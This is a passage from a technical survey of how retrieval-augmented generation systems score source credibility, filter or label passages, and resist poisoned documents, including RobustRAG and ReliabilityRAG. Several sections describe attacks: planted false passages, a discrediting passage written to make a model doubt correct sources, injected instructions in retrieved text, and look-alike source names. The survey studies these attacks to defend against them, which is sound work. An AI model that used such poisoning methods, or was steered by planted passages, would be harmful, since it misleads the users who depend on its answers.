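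A majority can also be wrong because it is out of date. While most sites still name Ruiz, the first one to report Lang's appointment is scored as less reliable, even though it is right. A publisher that regularly reports changes before its rivals could end up with a low score.

Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on real claims by two politicians and a news account on X, using Google News to check them. It estimated the three sources' reliabilities at 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, close to the shares of their claims that fact-checking had found true (0.165, 0.606 and 0.738). The politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, and the search presumably returned some articles that reported its verdicts. For the X account, where less had been published, the method judged 79.5% of claims correctly, compared with 73.8% for calling every claim true. The researchers expect more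 trouble on specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare, and when someone hacks a reliable account between updates of the scores.

### Ratings and background checks on publishers

A developer can instead use publisher ratings made by professionals or volunteers. Media Bias/Fact Check has volunteers research each outlet using a published method. Ge and colleagues placed its ratings next to passages in their prompts. According to *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), its three-level credibility rating reflects factual accuracy, bias, and traffic and longevity. A new or little-read outlet may therefore get a lower rating than its accuracy deserves.

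Expert ratings at least avoid ordinary readers' tendency to overestimate how trustworthy mainstream news media are. Ge and colleagues found that non-expert annotators marked about 95% of these outlets as trustworthy, and attributed the overestimate to the outlets' popularity.

Raters can't cover every site, so researchers have tried to automate their work. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposes having language models write media background checks, which are short texts on who owns and funds an outlet, its political leaning and which fact-checks it has failed. These texts are more informative than a single score. For example, a reader or model can see that an outlet has failed fact-checks on vaccines and judge whether that matters for a football result.

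Background checks normally need paid web searches, whose results change over time. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) provides a fixed collection of 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets, so researchers can compare models on the same evidence. The model first drafts a check from memory. A search then finds documents on topics such as the outlet's history and funding, a second model extracts the relevant passages, and the first model adds them to its draft one at a time.

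Nichols and colleagues compared the results with the texts written by Media Bias/Fact Check's volunteers, and the models did poorly. The best, GPT-4o mini, matched 28.3% of the facts in the human texts from memory and 29.9% with the documents. The documents raised GPT-5 mini's share from 24.8% to 27.8%, but it also contradicted more of the facts, 5.5% instead of 4.8%. This measure understates what the models found because it doesn't count true facts that the volunteers left out, but the documents clearly added little.

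Two of the researchers also read 108 of the checks without knowing which model had written them. Of the 34 checks on local outlets, 71% scored at most 1 out of 3 for how informative they were about credibility. In a typical one, the model wrote that there was no public record of *The Jackson Sun*, a Tennessee newspaper, failing a fact-check. This could mean the newspaper is accurate or that nobody has checked it, and a system that turns such a sentence into a score has to pick one reading. Updating the checks also caused errors. Llama-3.3-70B wrote that it had found no notable failed fact-checks for a Boston television station, then added that the station had been cited for distorting facts. It kept both statements because it had been instructed not to delete anything.

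Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, use an outlet's own articles to score it when nobody has written about the outlet. A language model that isn't given the publisher's name checks each article against search results and looks for bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. Newer articles count for more, with an article from year x weighted by 1 / (y − x + 1), where y is the year of the outlet's latest article. If that year is 2026, articles from 2026, 2025 and 2024 have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

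On outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, this weighting raised the accuracy of predicted factuality ratings from 90% to 95%, cutting errors from nine to four. The improvement is small in absolute terms, and the target is still the volunteers' rating. The weights also discount old articles slowly. An outlet with 300 accurate articles from 2023 and 50 false ones from 2026 would score 60% factual (a weighted count of 75 accurate to 50 false), although everything it has published this year is false.

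### Spreading user feedback over linked documents

When users notice that an answer is wrong, software can trace the answer back to the passages behind it. Few documents ever get such feedback, so *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) spreads it to related documents. Its system, TrustPropRAG, links documents that come from the same source or support each other, and separately links those that contradict each other. Many of the links come from a small language model that classifies whether one text supports or contradicts another.

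Each document i gets a trust score τᵢ between 0 and 1. The system chooses all the scores together so as to minimise the sum of

- w(τᵢ − τⱼ)² for each supporting pair, which pulls the two scores together,
- w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² for each contradicting pair, which makes it costly to trust both, and
- (τᵢ − y)² for each document with feedback, where y is close to 1 if users found it reliable and close to 0 if not.

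The weight w is the confidence in the link. Suppose an announcement names Lang, a news report agrees with it, and an old profile contradicts the report. Without feedback, scores of 1, 1 and 0 for these sources give a total of zero, but so do 0, 0 and 1, because the links only record which sources agree or disagree, not which are right. If a user confirms the announcement, only the first set of scores still gives zero. If that user is wrong, the error spreads to the other scores through the same links.

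When answering a question, TrustPropRAG ranks passages by 0.6 × trust + 0.4 × relevance and shows the model the trust scores. Li and Chen tested it on 300 questions from each of three sets. For half of the questions, they added made-up documents that contradicted the truth. With feedback on 30% of the documents, 77–96% of the top five passages were factual, compared with 38–57% for ordinary ranking. Exact-match accuracy, the share of responses containing the right answer, was 3 to 11 points higher than with the best rival method.

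A breakdown for GPT-4o mini on two of the question sets shows where the gain came from.

| Version | Factual passages in top five | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary RAG | 51% | 31% |
| Feedback without spreading | 62% | 36% |
| Spreading over support and contradiction links | 79% | 44% |
| Spreading over same-source links as well | 92% | 49% |

The third row is the fairest estimate. These two datasets have no information about sources, so Li and Chen invented it by putting only factual documents in some groups and only false ones in others. One correct label was therefore enough to classify a whole group, but real publishers produce a mix of true and false documents.

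The feedback was simulated too. Accuracy still improved when 40% of the labels were wrong, but those errors were random, so they partly cancel out when the system combines them. Real users may share a misconception and mark down the same true page, or an attacker may submit false ratings for a whole cluster of pages. Building the links took up to 18 minutes for about 1,000 documents, because the system compares every pair. At that rate, 100,000 documents would take nearly four months, so a larger system would have to compare only likely pairs.

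### Preferences that models learned in training

Asking a model to rate an outlet costs almost nothing. Eldifrawi and colleagues report that Yang and Menczer had nine models rate websites by name. The models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with each other but only at about 0.50 with those of human experts. The models probably share many errors, so averaging their ratings would not help much. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* reports that three models from 2024 overrated or underrated outlets depending on the outlets' political orientation.

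Models agree with experts more about famous outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) gave image-reading models screenshots of the same news articles under eight different mastheads and asked whether the source was credible. For one model, the odds of "yes" over "no" ranged from about 550 to 1 for *The New York Times* to about 1 to 100 for the *National Enquirer*. Its ranking of the outlets correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. With only eight outlets, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1, and the model rated the *Daily Mail* as credible when Media Bias/Fact Check did not.

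These preferences affect which information a model uses, even when nobody asks for a rating. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had 12 models choose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names between articles changed which articles most of the larger models chose. Telling the models not to favour any source barely reduced their preferences and sometimes strengthened them. Some preferences were sensible. Models chose research papers labelled with the name of the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were on health, but only 19% when they were on computer vision.

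The preferences also depend on how a source is named. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name and 53% of the time under its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that a forger could exploit this with a name that looks like a trusted one.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented both the sources and the facts so that real reputations would not affect the results. The 13 models they tested generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model asked directly which source was more credible gave the opposite of the preference it showed when using the sources, so a model's stated rating may not predict how it will treat a passage.

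Repetition could override the whole ranking. When two social media accounts made the same claim in two separate tables, every model preferred it to a government agency's claim. The same happened when both tables came from one account, but when a single table named both accounts, the models preferred the government's claim. The models were evidently reacting to the repeated text rather than the number of people behind it, so a retriever that returns two copies of a false page can undo the effect of a good source label. Telling the models to ignore repetition usually reduced its influence without restoring the original ranking.

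### A publisher's reputation and a single claim

All these methods give a publisher, or at best a page, one score for all its claims. But the *New England Journal of Medicine* is a far stronger source on drugs than on computer vision. Ranking sources by type has exceptions too. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A source with a good record can also publish a deliberate falsehood. A BBC reporter made up the ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists that several AI models repeated in early 2026.

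A model can also give a source's reputation more weight than the evidence in an article. Liao and Cao found that their main model still judged an article with obvious warning signs credible if it carried a respected masthead. The masthead affected the judgement about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the article's evidence did.

How much a publisher's record should count depends on what else the model knows. Suppose a publisher is right on 95% of claims and contradicts the model, and exactly one of them is right. If the model is right on a fraction m of such questions, and the two make mistakes independently, the chance that the publisher is right is

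0.95(1 − m) / [0.95(1 − m) + 0.05m].

For a question like who runs Norvane Pumps, m might be 0.5. The result is then 95%, and the model should accept the correction. For a question like which planet has the shortest day, m might be 0.98. The result is then 28%, and the model should keep its own answer, even though the publisher and its score are the same.

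## Filtering weak sources before the model reads them

Once each passage has a credibility score, a developer has to decide what to do with it. There are four common choices:

- Drop every passage that scores below a threshold.
- Multiply each passage's retrieval score by a number for the reliability of its source, called a prior, and pass on only the passages that then rank highest.
- Break the passages into single statements and pass on only those that score well.
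- Pass on everything, with the scores written next to the passages as labels, and let the model weigh them.

Only labelling gives the model a chance to correct a bad score. If the system passes on only the top five pages, the page ranked sixth is left out of the context, just like a page removed by a threshold.

### Reranking by source reliability

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon rank documents by

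score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s),

where sim is the similarity between the question q and the document d, and λ is the prior for the document's type of source s. For health questions they set λ by judgement at 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. To choose five documents, the system first fetches fifteen by similarity alone, since the prior can only promote documents that are already in the pool.

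The table applies these priors to two made-up searches in which the model has room for two pages.

| Question | Page | Answer | Similarity | Prior | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which planet has the shortest day? | Blog | Saturn | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| | Space agency fact sheet | Jupiter | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| | Journal article | Jupiter | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Who runs Norvane Pumps? | Local blog, this week | Lang | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
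| | Newspaper profile, two years old | Ruiz | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| | Trade association report, last year | Ruiz | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

In the first search, the blog matches the question best but falls to last place, and the model reads two correct pages. In the second, the same prior removes the only page that has the news. Even with a perfect similarity of 1, the blog would have scored only 0.50, too low to outrank the pages that were kept. A blog outranks a newspaper only when it is more than 1.5 times as similar to the question. The model is left with two pages that agree with its outdated memory, so nothing it reads conflicts with that memory. An age penalty like the one in Pan and colleagues' formula would keep the blog in the results, if the system detects that the answer may have changed.

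The prior can also perpetuate itself. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon added an optional step that uses simulated feedback to adjust the priors after each query, but only for retrieved sources. Over ten queries, the prior for government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995, while the prior for blogs stayed at 0.50 because no blog reached the top five. A type of source whose prior starts too low may therefore never be retrieved, which would leave its prior uncorrected.

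Reranking considerably raised the share of relevant documents in their test but did little to remove false ones. Ten of the 120 documents in the collection were written to mislead. Across the top five results for ten queries, these took 16 of the 50 places before reranking and 14 after. Their number fell on four queries, stayed the same on four and rose on two. The researchers suspect that on those two queries the priors pushed out harmless pages from weak sources and let false ones move up. A system that always fills five places will also admit a weak page whenever it runs out of better ones. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system for checking news articles that avoids this by requiring documents to pass both a relevance check and a trust check on their web domain. When too few qualify, the system uses only those.

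Even the small gain depends on a narrow threat model. Every false document was correctly labeled as AI-generated or user-written, so the formula always gave it a low prior. When the researchers gave false documents the labels of better sources, reranking was less effective at suppressing them. Ten queries are also too few to distinguish a drop of two places from chance.

### Keeping only trusted statements

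A document can be mostly right and wrong on one point, and then any score for the whole is a compromise. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, score single statements instead. Their system is for questions that require combining several facts, and it works as follows:

1. A language model breaks each document into statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Donald Duck, creation year, 1934).
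2. An evaluator, also a language model, scores each statement from 0 to 10 using its own knowledge. It checks that the subject and object exist, then whether the relation between them holds.
3. When a question arrives, the system ranks the statements by 0.4 × similarity + 0.6 × credibility.
4. Another model picks the statement that best helps to answer the question, or stops if it has enough. The system adds the chosen statement to the question and ranks the rest again, so each step looks for what is still missing. It follows several such chains at once and keeps the most probable.
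5. The answering model reads the five best chains. In a second version, it reads the documents from which those chains came.

One question asks which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon could use as its mascot under a handshake deal between Leo Harris and Walt Disney. A planted document claims that the deal was for Mickey Mouse. The system first picks a statement that the deal covered Donald Duck, then one that Donald Duck was created in 1934, and the model answers correctly.

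Jiang and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions from each of three sets, adding one false document per question. Ideal scores are 10 for every Wikipedia document and 1 for every false one. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy, first with ideal scores and then with the evaluator's scores.

| Method | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary RAG, no false document | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
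| Ordinary RAG | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Labels in the prompt | 48.4 → 38.5 | 30.7 → 23.4 | 20.1 → 15.3 |
| ReliableRAG, statements | 53.4 → 40.3 | 45.4 → 29.9 | 29.1 → 19.5 |
| ReliableRAG, source documents | 55.1 → 32.3 | 43.7 → 23.6 | 30.9 → 17.6 |

The statement version drops by 10 to 16 points when the evaluator's scores replace ideal ones. Its lead over simple labels shrinks from 5.0 points to 1.8 on HotPotQA, though it remains larger on the other two datasets. The version that goes back to the source documents drops the most and falls below the labels on HotPotQA, probably because a single true statement in a false document is enough to bring back the whole document.

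The evaluator separated true from false documents with an AUC of 0.86, but true from false statements with an AUC of only 0.67. Part of that gap comes from the measurement, which seems to treat every statement from a false document as false, although many are true. In a simplified version of the system without chains, replacing a small evaluator model with a larger one raised accuracy on HotPotQA from 34.4% to 41.3%.

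Building chains also contributed to the gain. With ideal scores on HotPotQA, the same ranking formula reached 47.9% accuracy when applied to whole documents and 47.5% when it passed on the best 20 statements without building chains. Only adding chains raised accuracy, to 53.4%. On MuSiQue, which has the hardest questions, the three figures were 16.3%, 22.8% and 29.1%, so scoring statements and building chains both helped.

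A serious weakness of the method is that it can discard true corrections, because the evaluator judges credibility from memory. If its training ended while Ruiz still ran Norvane Pumps, it might give the statement naming Ruiz a credibility of 0.9 and the one naming Lang 0.2. With a similarity of 0.8 each, the statements score 0.86 and 0.44, and the method drops the correction. Extraction makes this worse because it leaves only the statement that Lang is chief executive, without the date and publisher that would have supported it. The tests don't reveal this problem because their true documents came from Wikipedia and rarely contradicted what the evaluator knew.

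### Discarding compared with keeping

A developer with reasonable credibility scores still has to choose between removing weak passages and labelling them. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *CrAM*, using the same questions and scores. Each question came with four passages from Wikipedia and one false news-style piece, and GPT-3.5 scored all five for credibility. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

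| Treatment | Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-2-13B, Natural Questions | Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No false passage | 33.1 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 62.5 |
| False passage, no defence | 16.0 | 36.8 | 11.9 | 28.0 |
| Scores as labels | 24.2 | 49.5 | 11.2 | 20.5 |
| Discard below a threshold | 26.6 | 57.7 | 23.7 | 54.4 |
| Reduce attention to low scores | 30.7 | 62.2 | 25.1 | 56.2 |

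Discarding low-scoring passages beat labelling them in every case, and labelling left Llama-2-13B worse off than no defence. Deng and colleagues present the results as evidence against discarding because their own method did 1.4 to 4.5 points better. Their method reduces the weight a model gives to low-scoring passages as it reads, which requires access to the model's internals. Someone using a commercial model can only choose between discarding and labelling, and discarding worked better for the models tested.

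Better scores would not have reversed this, because these older models made poor use of labels. Discarding passages by ideal scores would leave exactly the four true ones, so the first row of the table gives the accuracy of that method. In that row, Llama-3-8B reached 33.1% on Natural Questions and 64.3% on TriviaQA, compared with 29.9% and 53.5% when it had ideal labels in the prompt.

A false passage can occasionally be worth keeping. With ideal scores, the attention method got 36.9% on Natural Questions, more than the model scored with no false passage. The false passages often mentioned the right answer to deny it, as in a claim that Einstein and not Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. *CrAM* (2024), a longer version of the paper, reports that accuracy fell to 33.8% when the researchers blanked out the right answers in the false passages. The effect would presumably be smaller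 on the web, where false pages don't always mention the right answer.

Pan and colleagues got more mixed results when they discarded documents with low credibility. They compared ordinary models that read only the remaining documents with their own fine-tuned model, which read all the documents with labels attached. The fine-tuned model did better on all seven question sets, but this comparison can't separate the effect of keeping documents from the effect of fine-tuning. Their results for models without fine-tuning allow a fairer comparison.

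| Model | Question set | Everything, no labels | Everything, with labels | Low scores discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Recent events | 57.9 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | News with fake articles | 23.1 | 40.8 | 29.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 36.8 | 40.2 | 32.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Recent events | 59.8 | 67.9 | 80.0 |
| Mistral-7B | News with fake articles | 20.4 | 31.5 | 22.3 |
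| Mistral-7B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.0 | 26.8 | 28.8 |

With all six untrained models, discarding weak sources beat credibility labels by about 10 to 15 points on recent events but trailed them by 2 to 12 points on the polluted news.

The number of useful documents per question may explain the difference. Suppose a filter wrongly drops 30% of true documents, independently. If any one of three documents would answer the question, at least one passes the filter 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). If only one document has the answer, it passes 70% of the time. If the question needs two documents together, both pass 49% of the time. Pan and colleagues collected three relevant documents for each question on recent events but only one genuine article for each news question. Questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA require combining several documents.

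The news questions were multiple choice with four options, so 29.1% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The filter must often have left GPT-3.5 without a usable article. Pan and colleagues' score takes the lower of relevance and reliability, so the filter would remove a genuine article along with the fakes if the retriever rated it as barely relevant.

Several documents don't protect a true correction in the same way, because the filter's errors on them aren't independent. A scorer whose training data named Ruiz as chief executive will give low scores to all three announcements that name Lang.

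Filtering looks best in *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026), which used 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten web pages from a mix of prominent and obscure sites. A model rated each site's authority from its web address alone, and the system kept the top one, three or five pages. Without a filter, the five models tested had accuracies between 50.8% and 58.3%, barely better than chance. Filtering by authority added 13 to 18 percentage points at each model's best setting, while choosing pages by relevance made most of the models less accurate.

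However, Yao and colleagues chose subjects where obscure sites tend to spread plausible errors, which gives an authority filter an advantage. They didn't test labelling weak pages, so the experiment can't show that removing them works better. They also note that a respected specialist blog can have a lower link-based authority score than a general news aggregator, and that such scores are slow to recognise new sources. A correction may appear first on a specialist blog or in a new source.

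Much of the benefit can also come from reordering passages rather than removing them. *InfoGain-RAG* (2025) ranks passages by how much each one helps the model answer, not by how credible it is. On TriviaQA, this ranking raised the accuracy of six models by 13 to 16 points, and discarding low-scoring passages added another 1 to 4.

### Whether to filter or let the model judge

Accurate scores matter more for filtering than for labeling, because a model can overrule a wrong label but can't recover a page that was removed. Ge and colleagues saw this when they added model-generated ratings for the publishers that their expert ratings didn't cover. Filtering had made almost no difference with the expert ratings alone, but with the extended set it lowered Llama-3.1's accuracy from 71.4% to 67.1% and Mistral's from 77.6% to 75.5%. Putting the same extended information in the prompt instead raised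 accuracy to 75.0% and 80.0%. The prompt also had the advantage of including full descriptions of the publishers, whereas the filter had to reduce each description to a single level.

Labels work only if the model uses them, though, and the models that ignored them in these tests were mostly small ones from 2023 and 2024. Newer models might do better. In MedMisBench, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 discounted claims attributed to a patient without being told to. None of the experiments here compared discarding weak sources with labelling them on a leading model from 2026, so the advantage Deng and colleagues measured for discarding may have shrunk or disappeared.

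A filter is easier to audit than a model that weighs sources itself. It can log each page it removes, with the score and the rule, and a developer who finds a wrong answer can lower the threshold and rerun the question. The only comparable record of a model's own weighing is its chain of thought, and in Jeripity Venkata's test a model could write nearly the same reasoning before opposite answers. The filter's advantage is smaller if a language model produces the scores, because the log then shows each page's score but doesn't reliably show the reason for it.

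Speed depends on how the system gets its scores. Looking up a publisher in a table takes almost no time, and removing pages shortens the prompt. Statement extraction shortens it even more. On HotPotQA, Llama-3-8B read an average of 156 tokens with ReliableRAG, compared with 580 with ordinary RAG. But the system also has to extract and score every statement, and each step of each chain needs a model call. Jiang and colleagues do the extraction and scoring in advance, which suits a fixed collection such as a company's manuals. A system that searches the live web would have to do this work while the user waits.

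A filter also hides disagreement between sources. In the Norvane example, the model reads two pages that name Ruiz and has no sign that a third named Lang, so it has no reason to lower its confidence, search the company's website or tell the user that reports differ. The subtitle of *AbsenceBench* (2025), "Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing", suggests that the model is unlikely to detect the omission by itself.

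A developer could have the software add a note that it left out a recent blog post with a different answer. The note would alert the model to the conflict without exposing it to the post's arguments, and an agentic system could look for a better source. However, a forger whose page fails the filter could still make the model less confident in a correct answer. These experiments didn't include such a note, so it isn't clear how often it would lead to a useful search and how often to a needless refusal.

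## Answering from each passage separately and combining the answers

Even after a filter removes some passages, the model still reads the rest together. If it instead answers from each passage or small group separately, a false passage can spoil only its own group's answer, and a developer can calculate in advance how much that passage can change the combined answer. This also limits the influence of a true passage that disagrees with the others.

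### How one passage takes over a joint answer

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how often altered evidence misled a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B that read all its passages together. The rate was 0.4% with no altered passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, on 921 questions with ten retrieved passages each and a single false passage planted in the collection. An attack succeeded if the response conveyed the planted answer and failed to give the right one. When the false passage stated a plausible wrong answer and the retriever found it, the attack succeeded on 49.3% of the questions that ordinary RAG had otherwise got right. When the passage was written to discredit the others, the attack succeeded on 81.9%.

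The discrediting passage starts by repeating the question, which makes the retriever almost certain to find it. It then attributes the correct answer to many outdated sources and claims that the latest data confirm a different one. This gives a model that reads all ten passages together a reason to doubt the other nine, but a model that reads the passage alone has no others to doubt. In Korn's results, the discrediting wording added 32.2 points to the attack success rate of ordinary RAG on questions where the retriever found both kinds of false passage. It made no measurable difference to a system that first answers from each passage separately.

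### Separate groups and a majority vote

Xiang and colleagues built a system called RobustRAG on this idea. It splits the k retrieved passages, in ranked order, into m = ⌈k/ω⌉ groups of up to ω consecutive passages. By default, each group is a single passage. The model answers the question from each group separately and replies "I don't know" if the group has no relevant information.

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG then takes a majority vote. Majority voting is also the simplest case of its certificate, a proof that the answer will stay the same whatever a limited number of passages contain. Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest day, the system retrieves ten passages, and a forger can get one page into the results. The forged page pushes out the lowest-ranked passage, so nine genuine ones remain. If six of them lead to "Jupiter", two to "Saturn" and one to no answer,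 then whatever the forged page contains, it can add at most one vote for Saturn, and Jupiter still wins six to three.

In general, the vote is safe if the winner's lead among the genuine passages is greater than the number of forged passages, k′. A five-to-four split is not safe, because one forged passage could produce a tie. If three of ten passages are forged, seven genuine ones remain. A five-to-one split is then safe, because the lead of four is greater than three, but a four-to-two split is not.

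A developer computes these certificates on a test set with known answers and clean passages. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly under any attack of the given size, even if the forger knows exactly how the system works.

### Combining keywords

Free-form answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG's keyword method deals with this in four steps:

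1. The model answers from each group. The software sets aside the "I don't know" replies and counts the n answers that remain.
2. The software extracts the informative words from each answer, such as names, nouns and numbers, along with phrases made of neighbouring informative words. It counts each keyword only once per answer, so a forger gains nothing by repeating a word.
3. It keeps the keywords that appear in at least μ = min(0.2n, 3) answers.
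4. The model answers the question again from an alphabetical list of the keywords that remain, without seeing any passages.

With ten answers, the threshold is 0.2 × 10 = 2 votes. If nine passages lead to "Jupiter" and a false one leads to "Saturn", Saturn has only one vote and drops out. The same happens to Lang if nine old profiles name Ruiz as the head of Norvane Pumps and the company's new announcement names Lang. Only the keywords reach the last step, so the model can't use the announcement's date or publisher there.

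With five answers or fewer, the threshold is at most one vote, so Saturn and Lang both stay on the list with one vote each. The model then has to choose from an alphabetical list that doesn't show how many passages supported each name.

The certificate for keywords comes from checking every keyword list that a forger could produce. Suppose there are nine genuine answers and one forged one, so a keyword needs two votes. Keywords with two or more genuine votes stay on the list whatever the forger does. A word that no genuine answer contains can get only one vote, so it is never listed. The forger therefore controls only the words with exactly one genuine vote, by repeating them or leaving them out. If there are three such words, there are 2³ = 8 possible lists. The developer has the model answer from each list and records the worst answer. Xiang and colleagues count a question as uncertified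 when it has more than 15 such words.

### Combining probabilities word by word

Keywords lose too much information in longer answers, such as a short biography. RobustRAG's decoding method combines the groups' predictions at every word. For each group, the model computes the probability of each possible next word, and the software adds up these probabilities across groups. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a margin η, the software chooses the word with the highest total. Otherwise it uses the word the model would have written without any passages. Every group then continues from the same text.

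A probability can't exceed 1, so one forged passage can add at most 1 to any word's total. If nine genuine passages give "Jupiter" a total of 6.5 and "Saturn" 1.5, a forged passage can reduce the lead from 5 to 4 but can't reverse it. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set the required margin, η, to 0, which makes any lead greater than 1 safe. For biographies, they tried η values of 1 and 4. With an η of 4 and a genuine lead of 4.5, the forger could reduce the lead to 3.5 and make the system fall back on the model's memory, but could not choose the word that appears.

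The method needs the model's next-word probabilities. Xiang and colleagues did not run it on GPT-3.5, because each word would have required separate calls to OpenAI's service.

### What RobustRAG gains and costs

The tests used small models from 2023, and each question came with ten passages from Google, one of them corrupted. GPT-4 wrote the false text, and the researchers repeated it ten times within the passage to make the attack stronger. The table gives percentages for short-answer questions.

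| Model and questions | Method | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy, false passage | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | Ordinary RAG | 69 | 0 | 16 | 80 |
| | Keywords | 71 | 38 | 72 | 15 |
| | Decoding | 62 | 37 | 56 | 11 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | Ordinary RAG | 57 | 0 | 33 | 38 |
| | Keywords | 56 | 31 | 55 | 9 |
| | Decoding | 53 | 36 | 51 | 5 |
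| GPT-3.5, RealtimeQA | Ordinary RAG | 65.4 | 0 | 51.6 | 31.6 |
| | Keywords | 56.4 | 37.8 | 51.6 | 4.6 |

RobustRAG kept the attack success rate at or below 15% across all the attacks, including injected instructions. Certified accuracy is much lower than accuracy under the attacks tested because it is calculated for the worst possible passage. On the first set, a better forged passage might push the keyword method's accuracy below 72%, but never below 38%. Certified accuracy was 69–71% on multiple-choice questions, which have few possible answers.

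On Mistral-7B, the keyword method did not reduce accuracy, while the decoding method lost 7 points without an attack and gained 40 with one. The decoding method therefore improves overall accuracy only when more than about 15% of questions come with a false passage. On GPT-3.5, the keyword method lost 9 points without an attack and gained none against a false passage, where accuracy was 51.6% with or without it. It did greatly reduce the number of planted answers, so GPT-3.5 must have given other wrong answers or none instead. This may still be useful where repeating a planted claim does more harm than failing to answer. Against injected instructions, the keyword method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 10.2% to 52.6%.

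Answering from each passage separately takes longer than ordinary RAG, but less than ten times as long because each call reads only one passage. On one GPU, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

Larger groups give the model more to work with in each call and generally raised accuracy when there was no attack. Putting all the passages in one group is ordinary RAG. In the decoding test on Mistral-7B, groups of three removed the whole 7-point loss. But ten passages split into threes make only four groups, so a single false passage spoils a quarter of the answers instead of a tenth. Two false passages in different groups could spoil half, too many for any vote to recover the right answer. With one passage per group, a vote can in principle still give the right answer when four of the ten passages are false.

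### Using rank to break ties

Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG to ignore the order of the search results when it combines the answers, because forgers can manipulate rankings and timestamps. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) disagree in the case of web search. They argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that search engine developers have spent two decades making results harder to manipulate, so it is harder for a forger to get a page into first place than into tenth.

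ReliabilityRAG also gets a separate answer from each passage and drops the "I don't know" replies. A small language model trained to spot contradictions then compares every pair of answers. The system looks for the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, choosing the set with higher-ranked passages if there is a tie. With five passages, for example, if {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} are both consistent and no larger set is, it takes {1, 2, 3}. The main model then answers from the full text of those passages, which keeps details that are lost in RobustRAG's keyword list.

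The table shows accuracy for GPT-4o mini with ten passages, first without an attack, then with an injected instruction in the top-ranked passage, and finally with the instruction in the tenth passage. The biography column gives a judge model's scores out of 100. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements.

| Method | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | Biographies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
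| Ordinary RAG | 77 / 49 / 64 | 66.6 / 31.2 / 41.0 | 81.0 / 65.6 / 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 / 68 / 70 | 60.4 / 57.6 / 59.4 | 61.2 / 60.4 / 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 / 70 / 76 | 66.0 / 59.6 / 65.4 | 80.1 / 77.9 / 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG loses at most about a point when no passages are corrupt, and its advantage over keywords is largest on biographies, where the full text matters most. But its proof is weaker than RobustRAG's. It assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are corrupt and that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes, and it shows only that a false passage becomes very unlikely to enter the chosen set as the number of passages grows. It doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy with ten passages.

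Checking every subset is practical for up to about 20 passages. For 50, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs of passages, have the model answer from each pair, and look for the largest consistent set of answers. Each passage's chance of selection is 0.9 times that of the one ranked above it, so the top passage should appear in about four of the 20 pairs, while the fiftieth has about a 2% chance of appearing in any of them. This explains why GPT-4o mini's accuracy on RealtimeQA was 77% both without an attack and with an attack on the last passage. The method would also leave out a genuine correction in fiftieth place about 98% of the time.

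### Two right answers and the use of debate

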